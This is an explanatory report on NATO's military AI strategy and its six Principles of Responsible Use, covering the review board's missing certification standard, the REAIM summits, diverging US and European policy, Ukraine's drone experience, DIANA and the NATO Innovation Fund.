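# NATO's AI strategy, its principles of responsible use and its defence innovation programmes

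## What NATO's AI strategy says and how it changed in 2024

NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, adopted its first artificial intelligence (AI) strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. The strategy centres on six Principles of Responsible Use, which are political commitments about how members will develop and use military AI. It also includes plans to adopt AI faster, test it and protect it from interference.

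NATO's members, which it calls Allies, decide by consensus. They adopt a text without a vote once no government objects, whether in the North Atlantic Council, where every Ally has a seat, or at a meeting of ministers or leaders. Most of the forces and weapons that would fight for NATO belong to individual Allies, which buy them with their own money under their own rules. NATO itself owns headquarters and a few shared systems, including a fleet of radar aircraft and a few surveillance drones. Allied Command Operations, with its headquarters (SHAPE) at Mons in Belgium, plans and runs military operations. Allied Command Transformation, in Norfolk, Virginia, works out what forces and methods the Alliance will need next. The NATO Communications and Information Agency buys, runs and defends the shared computer and communications networks.

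NATO can therefore apply an AI policy directly to the software in its own headquarters, but the policy takes effect for a German drone or a French targeting system only if that country's government acts on it.

### From a technology list to a strategy

NATO's AI strategy grew out of a broader roadmap for emerging and disruptive technologies, which NATO leaders agreed in December 2019. The roadmap covered seven areas: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space. In February 2021 defence ministers endorsed an overarching strategy, "Foster and Protect". It aims to foster the development and adoption of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and to protect that technology, and the companies and laboratories behind it, from hostile states. The chronology in NATO's *Innovation and technology* shows how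 the seven areas became nine. Two annual reports added three areas (novel materials, energy and propulsion, and next-generation communications networks), and the second report no longer listed data as a separate area.

While NATO was preparing its AI strategy, the deputy head of its Innovation Unit described the thinking behind it in an article (NATO, 2020). The work started from principles that some Allies had already announced and from eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons from talks at the United Nations. The official also borrowed a distinction between three kinds of AI from the think tank RAND. Enterprise AI handles tasks such as payroll, where a failure does little harm. Operational AI, such as the control software of an uncrewed vehicle, can kill when it fails. Mission support AI, used for logistics or intelligence, falls somewhere between the two. The official thought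 these categories might help in writing principles that took account of risk. Ministers eventually adopted a single set of principles for all types of application, with no tiers in the public wording.

Defence ministers agreed the strategy on 21 October 2021, and NATO (2021) released a summary with the announcement. NATO has not published the full document, as Kaushik (2021) noted at the time in *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Releasing even a summary was unusual, as David van Weel, then the assistant secretary general responsible for AI, said in a webinar covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine: "We are not known, at NATO, for publishing a lot."

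Outsiders therefore know the exact wording of the principles but little about funding or the division of labour. In an analysis quoted by Army Technology, Simona Soare of the International Institute for Strategic Studies found no dedicated funding line and no clear allocation of roles among NATO and national bodies. The first uses were reportedly modest: mission planning, maintenance and logistics, data analysis, cyber defence and office work. More complex operational uses would follow as political acceptance grew.

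### The four aims and the six principles

In the summary, NATO sets itself four aims:

- to lead by example in the responsible development and use of military AI;
- to speed up adoption and make Allied systems work together;
- to protect Allied AI and the Allies' ability to innovate;
- to guard against malicious use of AI by states and other actors.

The work of turning the principles into practice appears under the third aim, as one of several "security policy considerations".

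The sentence introducing the principles commits Allies and NATO to them for the applications that they "develop and consider for deployment", at the various stages of the life cycle. Read strictly, this could cover only systems that meet both conditions, which would leave out research prototypes and perhaps finished products from a vendor. A looser reading, that it covers whatever Allies build and whatever they think of fielding, fits better with the mention of the whole life cycle. Either way, the commitment is political. Rain Liivoja, a scholar of international law, compared seven sets of such principles and treats all of them as legally non-binding guidance (Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*).

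The first principle is lawfulness. Allies will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law, "as applicable". States disagree about how far human rights treaties bind their forces abroad and in battle, and the phrase "as applicable" lets each government keep its own position. Liivoja interprets the separate principle of lawfulness as a signal that obeying the law is necessary but not sufficient for responsible use.

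The principle of responsibility and accountability requires people to apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and requires "clear human responsibility", so that someone can answer for the outcome. It does not specify whether the commander, the operator, the developer or the state must answer, or how much judgment is appropriate. Liivoja finds that phrases of this kind raise about as many questions as they answer, but doubts that anyone could write a more precise rule that held for every AI system. The control that the law requires varies with the system and the setting, and differs, for example, between a missile-defence system over open sea and a strike drone over a city.

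Explainability and traceability mean that applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review procedures and verification by NATO, nations or both. The strategy does not specify who must understand the system, though a programmer, a pilot and a parliamentary committee would each need a different explanation. The law of armed conflict has no general rule that soldiers must understand their equipment, and Liivoja observes that nobody expects a rifleman to know the physics of projectiles. But commanders must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians when they choose weapons, and they can hardly do this without knowing what a system can and cannot do.

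Reliability is the most concrete of the six principles. Each application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and its safety, security and robustness will be tested within those uses for as long as it is in service. An inspector could check both, but the principle sets no pass mark and allows national as well as NATO certification, so two Allies could hold similar systems to different standards.

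Governability concerns how people and machines work together. People must be able to notice and prevent effects that nobody intended, and to intervene when a system does not behave as it should, for instance by switching it off. This principle goes further than the law of armed conflict. Liivoja gives the example of an AI system that tends to cause friendly fire. No rule of armed conflict protects soldiers from their own side's weapons, but such a system would clearly fail to meet the governability principle.

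The last principle, bias mitigation, commits Allies only to taking "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets. A later passage of the summary mentions bias based on individual traits such as gender and ethnicity, but does not specify how much bias would keep a system out of service.

NATO calls the principles a "baseline" for Allies and says they do not affect or supersede existing national or international obligations, so an Ally with stricter rules keeps them. Allies with laxer rules have promised the others to meet the baseline, but the summary contains no procedure for enforcing that promise. The Data and AI Review Board, which ministers created a year later, is a forum that helps Allies apply the principles. The firmest procedural promise is that NATO will carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying its own AI systems.

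### The American model

Much of this wording follows a US text. In February 2020, after its advisory Defense Innovation Board had spent 15 months on them, the Pentagon adopted five principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (US Department of Defense, 2020) already contains the phrases "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "explicit, well-defined uses", and it includes testing across entire life cycles. When Stanley-Lockman surveyed American allies in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021), shortly before the NATO strategy came out, only the United States had formally adopted such principles for defence.

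NATO expanded on the Pentagon's principles by making lawfulness a separate principle, where the Pentagon had taken it for granted. It also added explainability to traceability, and human-machine interaction to governability. NATO replaced "equitable" with the narrower term "bias mitigation", although the duty is almost the same.

NATO's principles lost some of the precision of the American text. The American text makes Defense Department personnel responsible for AI, while NATO's states that responsibility "shall apply" without specifying to whom. The American text also calls for "relevant personnel" to understand the technology and for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. NATO's version omits both the personnel and the word "auditable". Under reliability, the American text calls for testing of effectiveness, which NATO's replaces with robustness. NATO then needed the consent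 of 30 governments, which gave it good reason to prefer vaguer wording, but the published record does not show who asked for which change.

Van Weel saw verification as the advance over the American model. Principles "need to be verifiable as well", he said in a webinar, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He described a plan for test centres alongside universities where Allies could have AI verified against common protocols.

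### What changed in July 2024

NATO leaders endorsed the revised strategy at their Washington summit, twenty months after the launch of ChatGPT. As in 2021, NATO published only a summary, which differs from the earlier one as follows.

| Subject | 2021 summary | 2024 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of AI | AI in general | Generative AI; multi-purpose "frontier or foundation" models as distinct from narrow AI |
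| Desired outcomes | No list (the strategy had six) | A list of nine |
| Testing | National test centres that "could support" NATO | An Alliance-wide testing landscape that "will utilize" a network of test centres |
| Workforce | Technical and policy talent within NATO | Retraining, new job roles, technical experts inside military operations |
| Data | Secure and relevant data infrastructure | Quality data as a precondition; a possible shortage of public training data |
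| Energy | No mention | The power demand of computing-heavy AI, as an issue that merits attention |
| Disinformation | Campaigns to make the public distrust military AI | Campaigns that affect elections, divide societies and demoralise armed forces |
| Gender | Bias in Allied systems | Also gendered narratives as a weapon, and gender-based violence by technical means |
| Principles | Six, with full wording | The same six, by name |

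The four aims hardly changed. The clearest change in tone is on generative AI, which NATO considers it "vital" to use "as soon as possible". Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) found the Alliance relatively optimistic about the technology and noted that the summary did not specify what NATO should use it for.

Only one of the nine outcomes comes with a means of pressing Allies to act. It calls on them to take "measurable steps" to build AI into their forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which the Alliance sets each member capability targets and reviews its progress. The other eight cover use cases for NATO's own organisation, a trained workforce, standards and assessment tools, the monitoring of trends, testing, interoperability, international norms, and the overlap between AI and other new technologies. The public summary never included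 the earlier six outcomes, so outsiders cannot tell which of the nine are new and which are reworded.

The change from "could" to "will" on testing is real, and Breaking Defense drew attention to it. The test centres belong to the network of DIANA, NATO's start-up accelerator, and Allied facilities must now be able to determine whether an application is safe to use and in line with the principles. But according to the same summary, NATO still needs to "strengthen its understanding" of what testers, laboratories and certification bodies exist, and is still working towards a baseline of recommended practice. Allies had promised life-cycle testing in 2021 but had not settled how to do it by 2024.

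The strategy mentions energy in half a sentence and makes no commitment on it. The same paragraph raises the governance problems that arise when armed forces adopt products from the civilian market.

The 2024 revision left the six principles unchanged, and NATO's website still listed them at the end of November 2026. The reliability principle is hard to apply to foundation models because it assumes a well-defined use, and these models are marketed for many. Allies can address this by defining a specific use for the model, such as "summarise logistics reports for a staff officer", and testing only that use. This works as long as the officer does not also use the model for untested tasks, such as choosing bombing targets. The revised summary says that multi-purpose models carry different risks from narrow ones, but it sets no separate rule for them.

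### Whether the principles rule anything out

The six principles do not require Allies to give up any weapon or any use of AI. In October 2022, ministers confirmed that the principles apply to autonomous systems that use AI. On lethal autonomous weapons, NATO aligned itself with the UN guiding principles of 2019, under which humanitarian law "continues to apply fully", and added no ban of its own. A critic can fairly say that almost any system would pass if a government were willing to call its level of human judgment appropriate. According to Soare, in the analysis quoted by Army Technology, some Allies had a similar worry from the start and found the six principles not detailed enough, while others feared that too much stress on norms would give rivals an advantage.

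Defenders of the principles can answer the charge of emptiness by pointing to the law on which the principles rest. That law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can limit as it requires, and Liivoja suggests that this could include a weapon that is prone to unexpected behaviour and has no means of being switched off. This is a good answer to the charge, but a weaker one to the question of what NATO added, because the prohibition would apply without any strategy.

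The better defence of the strategy's lack of detail is that Allies at very different stages had to sign it. Stanley-Lockman found that in 2021 France had a published military AI strategy, while Germany and the Netherlands had barely begun to set out their views. The French strategy tied the ability to audit algorithms to national sovereignty and to independence from American as well as Chinese technology. She also argued that even a thin common text was worth having, because coalition forces may be unable to operate together if one partner thinks another's systems rest on unacceptable legal or ethical assumptions. Van Weel gave a further reason for restraint, arguing that governments should not over-regulate before they know that they can defend themselves within the rules, for instance against a swarm of AI-guided drones.

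Allied policies on autonomous weapons remain far apart. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, Germany and France have since 2021 promoted a binding ban on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, together with rules to keep all others under human control. The United States joined Russia in removing safeguards from a draft UN text in 2026, according to a Washington Post report relayed in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

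NATO's six principles give Allies no test for settling a dispute over whether humans must choose targets. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and engaging targets, To Vima reports. By June 2026 British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets, and other NATO countries were debating similar steps, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). If Britain dropped the requirement, it could still maintain that its forces exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, as the NATO wording asks, and another Ally could dispute this.

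## How the principles are checked and promoted abroad

The Data and AI Review Board is NATO's main body for putting the principles into practice. Defence ministers agreed to create it on 13 October 2022. NATO said the board would "govern" responsible AI and data use across the NATO Enterprise (NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies), but its powers are more limited than that word suggests.

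### The powers of the Data and AI Review Board

Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. NATO (2023) reported that the members at a February 2023 meeting included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists. NATO experts also attended, as did representatives of Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined the Alliance.

Under its published mandate, the board writes toolkits, guides NATO's own bodies in using them and shares what it learns with Allies. Inside NATO, the people who run AI projects periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. Allies can choose whether to use the toolkits. The mandate gives the board no power to stop a NATO or Allied project, and the board is instructed not to "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

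Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, has said the board sets limits as well as giving guidance, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. The board's mandate does not specify how it would enforce a limit.

The board has no veto, but it could still have influence if funders insisted on its approval before releasing money. The mandate goes partway towards this by requiring NATO's own bodies to ensure compliance with a certification standard once the board has issued one. Until then, the only check the mandate provides on individual projects is self-assessment.

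### What became of the certification standard

The board started work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year. The standard was to cover data projects as well as AI and to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", especially for governability, traceability and reliability. The mandate calls it a process standard, which normally certifies how a team works rather than how well its product performs. A team could therefore pass by testing and documenting properly, even if the test results were mediocre.

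On 28 November 2023 David van Weel still expected the board to finish within weeks, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). NATO does not appear to have announced since that the board finished.

Later evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the standard was delayed. In *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, the NATO adviser Nguyen (2024) listed the creation of the board among NATO's milestones, but no finished standard. The list consists mostly of strategies and plans, so a standard might not have qualified. The revised strategy of July 2024 is stronger evidence, because NATO was still working towards its baseline for testing and certification, which would be odd if a standard were already in force. Around the time of the DIANA accelerator's 2026 intake, McDermid, writing for the NATO Association of Canada, described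 a certification framework as still in development. However, the association is not part of NATO, and she may have relied on older announcements.

The public record therefore does not show whether the board abandoned the standard, replaced it with toolkits or finished it and kept it internal. NATO never published the full 2021 strategy, so an internal standard is possible. But NATO meant the standard to tell companies what the alliance expected of them, and start-ups could not follow it without access to it.

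The board does not appear to have published a toolkit either. NATO released a study of meaningful human control over military AI in January 2026, but it came from the alliance's Science and Technology Organization, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). The Pentagon, by contrast, published a Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. A year later, according to Breaking Defense, it had published or was preparing versions for other users, including foreign allies.

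### An illustration: finding vehicles in satellite images

To see what a proper check would involve, suppose a company offers NATO a model that picks out military vehicles in satellite images. The example and the figures below are invented, but the case is realistic because NATO was already piloting AI for imagery analysis in 2022.

The reviewer tests the model on 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles and the rest are buses, tractors, sheds and so on. The model detects 95% of the military vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else:

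- correct flags: 95% of 100 = 95;
- missed vehicles: 5;
- false flags: 1% of 9,900 = 99.

The analyst receives 194 flags, and slightly more than half of them are wrong. The company could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 99%, because the model classifies 9,896 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A model that never flagged anything would be useless, but it would classify 9,900 objects correctly.

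The result also depends on where NATO uses the model. In a quieter region with only 10 military vehicles among 10,000 objects, the same error rates would produce about 10 correct flags and 100 false ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Because the test includes only 100 vehicles, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 89% and 98%.

Whether this is good enough depends on the use. An analyst who would otherwise search all 10,000 objects by eye would probably welcome a list of 194. The same list would be a disaster as a set of targets for automatic attack. This is why the reliability principle ties testing to a well-defined use. The other principles call for different evidence:

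| Principle | Evidence that a reviewer would need | What NATO's published texts require |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | A legal opinion on the intended use, including whether the model is part of a weapon or method of warfare that needs a legal review; rules for confirming a target | Compliance with applicable law; no set form of review |
| Responsibility and accountability | The posts of those who approve the model, check its flags and act on them; training records; the time available for each flag | Appropriate judgment and care, and clear human responsibility; no named posts |
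| Explainability and traceability | The origin of the training images; a log linking each flag to an image, a model version and an analyst's decision | Understandable applications, review procedures, and verification by NATO or nations; no specific records |
| Reliability | Error rates for each intended use, with new tests after updates | Well-defined uses and testing throughout the life cycle; no pass mark |
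| Governability | A trial in which operators notice that the model is failing, switch it off and carry on by hand | The ability to detect unintended consequences and to intervene; no set trial |
| Bias mitigation | Error rates by region, season, terrain and type of vehicle | Proactive steps to minimise unintended bias; no limit on what remains |

If the 194 flags arrive within an hour, a single analyst has less than 19 seconds for each, and "clear human responsibility" may then mean little more than recording who is responsible. An average can hide bias. A false-alarm rate of 1% could consist of 0.5% for four-fifths of the objects and 3% for the remaining fifth, perhaps because the model misclassifies one region's farm machinery as armoured vehicles. People in that region would then bear most of the risk from the model's mistakes.

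The 2024 strategy is stricter on data than the principle itself, because it calls for quality data that "does not include unintended bias". Hardly any real collection of images would meet that standard if it were taken literally.

For almost every principle, NATO's texts set the goal but leave the reviewer to decide what evidence shows it has been met. For NATO's own projects, the first reviewer is the project owner, who has an interest in a good result. NATO does not appear to have published a template or a completed example of the risk or impact assessments it promised in 2021.

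### The REAIM summits

Allies have also promoted responsible military AI outside NATO, mainly through the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, which is open to governments, companies, academics and campaigners. None of its outcome documents is legally binding.

The first summit took place in The Hague in February 2023 and drew about 2,000 delegates, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action*. Fifty-seven states endorsed the Call to Action, including the United States and China. The hosts had not invited Russia. The text mainly committed governments to keep talking and share good practice, and Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* found it "relatively unspecific". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the commitments weak.

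The United States went further than the other participants by using the summit in The Hague to launch its own Political Declaration. The declaration has twelve guidelines, including legal reviews and oversight by senior officials for high-consequence uses such as weapons. NATO as an organisation also took part and shared its experience of putting principles into practice. That experience was still limited, since the board had begun work on the certification standard only eight days earlier.

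At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a Blueprint for Action, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The blueprint covers compliance with law, human responsibility, reliability, explainability and appropriate human involvement, so it overlaps heavily with NATO's principles, though the ministry's account of the summit does not mention NATO. Lee reported for Reuters, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, that the United States endorsed the blueprint and China did not.

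Support fell at the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 states attending, 35 signed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published on 26 February, gives a total of 40. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45 names and does not include the United States or China.

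Twenty-four of the 45 are Allies. Besides the United States, the missing Allies are Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Their absence does not prove that they object to the text. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Poland and the Baltic states border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they may have wanted to avoid differing publicly with Washington, but this is an inference.

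The smaller group signed the most practical of the three documents. In the text published by REAIM (2026), governments are invited to:

- write testing requirements into their procurement procedures;
- link each system to the uses for which they have tested it;
- keep audit trails and report incidents;
- train personnel on a system before they use it in operations;
- consider appointing a senior official for responsible AI.

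Several of these would supply evidence that NATO's published texts do not call for, such as the log in the satellite example. However, verbs such as "consider", "encourage" and "promote" leave much to discretion. The text also omits three of the five core recommendations of the Global Commission on REAIM, the expert body that the Dutch government had announced in The Hague. According to RSIS, these are a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

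NATO as an organisation has no visible role in the A Coruña outcome. The listed endorsers are all states, and the document does not name the Alliance. The closest link in the years between was the Global Commission's last meeting, held in The Hague in June 2025 in the margins of NATO's summit there, according to HCSS's *Fifth GC REAIM Meeting The Hague during the 2025 NATO Summit* (2025). HCSS, a Dutch think tank that served as the commission's secretariat, hosted the meeting and praised NATO's leading role in responsible military AI. In its 2024 strategy, NATO had promised to use its "convening power" to influence international norms, but individual governments have done nearly all the visible work at REAIM, above all the Dutch, the South Koreans and, until 2024, the Americans.

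### The Parliamentary Assembly and Resolution 495

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly has taken a firmer position on autonomous weapons than NATO itself. Its Resolution 495 backs a convention on AI in lethal autonomous weapons, while NATO has only affirmed that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons.

The Assembly is made up of members of Allied countries' national parliaments. It is institutionally separate from NATO and is not its legislature. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2026) describes its role as building support for NATO and linking Allied governments with their citizens. Its members meet the North Atlantic Council, as 150 parliamentarians did in February 2026, but cannot instruct it. Resolution 495 therefore changes NATO policy only if the Allied governments, including the American one, agree to adopt its aim.

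### The American change of course

The refusal to sign in A Coruña fits a wider change in US policy. In a November 2026 brief for the Estonian think tank ICDS, Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder argue that the second Trump administration has "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy". They cite National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which calls for faster military adoption of frontier AI and for protecting American models from Chinese influence, and the Pentagon's new AI strategy, which has similar aims. In their view, Washington now puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while European governments do not treat speed as an end in itself and concentrate on making AI safe, transparent and accountable.

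The American case for adopting AI quickly rests on competition with China. According to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 states that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI to keep their military superiority. If a rival fields useful systems first, delay would also endanger American troops and the Allies they defend. NATO accepted part of this argument long ago, when it told its own review board not to slow adoption unnecessarily. Speed is also compatible with testing, and the same plan proposes a virtual proving ground.

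The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, still offers the Responsible AI Toolkit, which project teams can use to check their work against the department's ethical principles. The toolkit's web page refers to the "DoW", for Department of War, a name the administration introduced in September 2025, so somebody has updated the page under the current leadership. The page is weak evidence of what programmes actually do, and the toolkit is a self-evaluation, much like the one in NATO's mandate. Still, the page suggests that the Pentagon has changed its priorities without formally repealing the principles on which NATO modelled its own.

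European Allies are less united than the contrast implies. Britain has been reconsidering its rule on humans choosing targets, and seven European Allies did not join the A Coruña list. The ICDS brief urges European Allies to deploy military AI faster and to build the industry they need to do so without the United States.

The practical problem is in procurement. According to the brief, European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would keep complying with the shared principles. If American buyers no longer insist on the same evidence, American suppliers have less reason to produce it. A European defence ministry can still require error rates, logs and trials in its own contracts, but there is no published NATO standard from which it can copy these requirements.

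## Lessons from Ukraine and support for new companies

Ukraine has held off a larger Russian army partly by putting cheap new technology into service quickly and combining it with conventional forces. NATO describes this ability as a fundamental pillar of Ukraine's defence. Since 2024 the Alliance has set up several programmes based on Ukraine's experience, most of them aimed at companies that do not normally sell to armed forces.

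The first lesson is that a drone costing a few hundred or a few thousand dollars can destroy a vehicle worth millions, so an army can afford to lose many drones. Kliman (2026) argues in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* that armies still need expensive platforms but now also need large numbers of low-cost systems that work together.

Speed matters because both sides keep adapting. When Russian jammers block the radio frequency a drone uses, Ukrainian engineers may change the radio or the software within weeks, whereas a traditional arms contract can fix a design for years. Software matters because a drone that spots an artillery gun is of little use unless the gun's position reaches someone who can fire at it before it moves.

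### What AI adds to the drones

Drones can do much of this without AI. A pilot wearing video goggles can steer a small explosive drone into a vehicle by hand, either over a radio link or through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone and is immune to radio jamming. AI has three main uses in this kind of warfare:

- **Guidance:** when jamming cuts the radio link, software on board keeps tracking the object that the pilot selected and steers the drone through the last stretch.
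- **Target recognition:** a model picks out likely vehicles or guns in the video, so the operator has less to search.
- **Data fusion:** software combines reports from drones, satellites and radars into one map and works out, for example, that three sightings are of the same tank.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, the average number of drones needed for one hit would fall from between five and ten to fewer than two. These are wartime estimates, not the results of a controlled trial, and the gain would be smaller where there is little jamming.

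This kind of guidance is hard to reconcile with NATO's governability principle, which calls for the ability to intervene when a system does not behave as intended, because the software takes over when the operator has lost contact and can no longer call off the attack. A government could limit the risk by restricting how far or how long the drone may fly on its own. The principle sets no such limit, so an Ally that copies Ukrainian practice will have to decide for itself whether to set one. Kliman notes that the United States, Israel and Ukraine already use AI for targeting, while European Allies have generally been more restrained.

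During Exercise Hedgehog 2025 in Estonia, about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 other simulated strikes in roughly half a day, according to a February 2026 column in The Wall Street Journal. The result suggests that the Allied units were poor at hiding from drones. It is weak evidence about AI, because the Ukrainians' piloting skills, drones and software all contributed, and simulated strikes leave out some of the difficulties of real ones.

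NATO and Ukraine study lessons from the war together at the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC), which opened in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in February 2025. There is little public evidence of what Allied forces have changed because of its work.

### Joint projects, test ranges and Drone Edge

NATO's main joint technology programme with Ukraine is UNITE – Brave NATO, which the two sides launched in November 2025 and fund together. It has up to EUR 50 million for technology that meets urgent battlefield needs. The first competition, which opened to industry in March 2026, offers EUR 10 million in contracts for air defence and for stopping drones, a significant sum for a small company but too little to equip an army.

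In October 2026 the DIANA accelerator also signed a memorandum with Ukraine on developing and testing technology together (NATO, 2026). According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (2026), this is DIANA's first such agreement with a partner country and brings extra funding for joint projects and closer ties with JATEC.

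Allies are also opening ranges where companies can test products under military conditions. Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden agreed in June 2025 to set up a network of NATO Innovation Ranges. The Finnish range, which specialises in communications, held the first event that December. The Latvian range, which specialises in uncrewed systems, began its first campaign of testing, evaluation, verification and validation in March 2026. These checks show whether a system meets its specification and suits its intended use, so the range could produce the evidence that the reliability principle calls for. NATO does not appear to have published the pass criteria or the results.

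The largest sum so far is for defence against drones. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, Allies launched Drone Edge, through which NATO says they are investing over USD 40 billion in counter-drone systems over five years. Allies also want to increase the number of drone operators fivefold before 2028, partly through NATO's existing multinational flight training scheme.

Both figures are hard to check because the announcement does not give the number of operators Allies have now, or how much of the USD 40 billion was already in national budgets. *Assessing Ankara* (2026), an outside review of the summit, gives some reason for caution, noting that defence companies had reportedly held back news of deals worth billions of dollars to announce them there.

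On 5 November 2026 NATO (2026) opened the counter-drone marketplace it had promised under Drone Edge. The marketplace is meant to offer Allies systems that are tested, compatible with NATO equipment and available to buy. A trusted "NATO-tested" label could partly substitute for the missing AI certification standard, at least for these products. But the short text that launched Drone Edge mentions neither AI nor the Principles of Responsible Use, and a test of whether a system can shoot down drones need not cover how it distinguishes hostile drones from friendly ones.

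### How DIANA works

DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, is a NATO body that helps start-ups turn civilian or dual-use technology into something armed forces can use. A company goes through the following steps:

1. DIANA publishes a challenge, which describes a military problem and leaves the solution open. The first challenges, according to Sprenger (2023), in *NATO picks first flock of startup pitches in push for fresh tech*, concerned undersea sensing, energy resilience and secure information sharing.
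2. Companies apply, and DIANA selects a cohort.
3. Each company receives a grant, typically EUR 100,000 in the first phase. The founders give up no shares in return.
4. An accelerator site provides training and mentoring, including on how armed forces buy things, which many founders have never had to learn.
5. The company can use DIANA's affiliated test centres, many of which have equipment that a start-up could not afford.
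6. DIANA takes a smaller group into a second phase and introduces them to possible military users. Any order has to come from an Ally or a NATO body with a budget.

Applications to DIANA have nearly tripled since its first cohort, and the number of companies accepted has more than tripled. In November 2023 it chose 44 companies from over 1,300 applicants, or about 3.4%. For the 2026 cohort it announced 150 companies from 3,680 applicants, or about 4.1%.

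The second phase is far more selective. DIANA advanced ten companies from its first cohort (Albon, 2024, *NATO shepherds 10 firms whose tech could help the alliance*). The NATO Innovation Fund reported that in a later round, the Finnish airship maker Kelluu was one of 15 companies to reach the second phase out of 2,600 applicants.

Sources disagree about the size of DIANA's network. NATO announced in March 2024 that DIANA would have 23 accelerator sites and 182 test centres in 28 countries, and its website still lists that milestone. Kliman, writing in July 2026, counts 16 accelerators. The lower number is the better guide to the network's current size, because it is more than two years newer and the 23 came from an announcement of an expansion. There is no public explanation for the difference. The number of test centres is still growing. *Romania strengthens position in NATO’s innovation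 network* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that DIANA's board has approved a 2027 budget that includes five new ones in Romania.

DIANA does not appear to have published how many of its companies have gone on to win military contracts, which is the most important figure. There are individual successes, but they do not show what share of the companies find a military customer. Nor has DIANA published how many AI products its centres have checked against the six principles, although the 2024 strategy assigned that task to the network.

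DIANA has begun working more closely with particular users. In July 2026, it advanced ten companies' AI and software in a challenge on military decision-making, according to Halldale Group's *NATO Selects Ten Companies for Decision Challenge*.

### The NATO Innovation Fund

A DIANA grant can pay for a prototype, but a company that wants to hire engineers and build a factory needs investors. The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund, which buys shares in young companies and aims to sell them later at a profit. NATO launched the fund, but it operates outside NATO's structures and makes its own investment decisions.

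The NATO Innovation Fund's money comes from governments. About half of its investors are defence ministries, and others are state-backed investment firms such as Finland's Tesi, according to Sifted's *Inside the unravelling of the €1bn NATO Innovation Fund* (2025). For most of its existence, the fund had 24 participating Allies and EUR 1 billion.

On 21 November 2026, Canada became the 25th ally to join the NATO Innovation Fund and the first from North America (Canada's Department of National Defence, *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund*, 2026). It had declared its intention to join in 2023. Its contribution of EUR 64.59 million takes total commitments past EUR 1.1 billion (Dina, *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*, 2026).

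The seven Allies still outside the fund are the United States, France, Albania, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovenia. The absence of the first two matters most. Lunden (2026), in *NATO Innovation Fund appoints a president, Ari Kristinn Jónsson*, points out that the fund was therefore not investing in the United States, which has the most valuable defence start-ups, or in France, arguably the only European country with a large AI model developer. Companies in the portfolio can still sell to both countries.

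The NATO Innovation Fund usually makes a first investment of between EUR 3 million and EUR 15 million in a company and reserves more for later rounds, according to its *The only fund built for the Alliance*. It concentrates on the early stages, from the first serious funding round ("seed") to the round when a company has a working product and starts to expand ("Series B"). It also invests in specialist funds that know their national markets. As of March 2026 it was not backing companies that sell only to the military, which excludes many of the firms that have grown up around the war in Ukraine.

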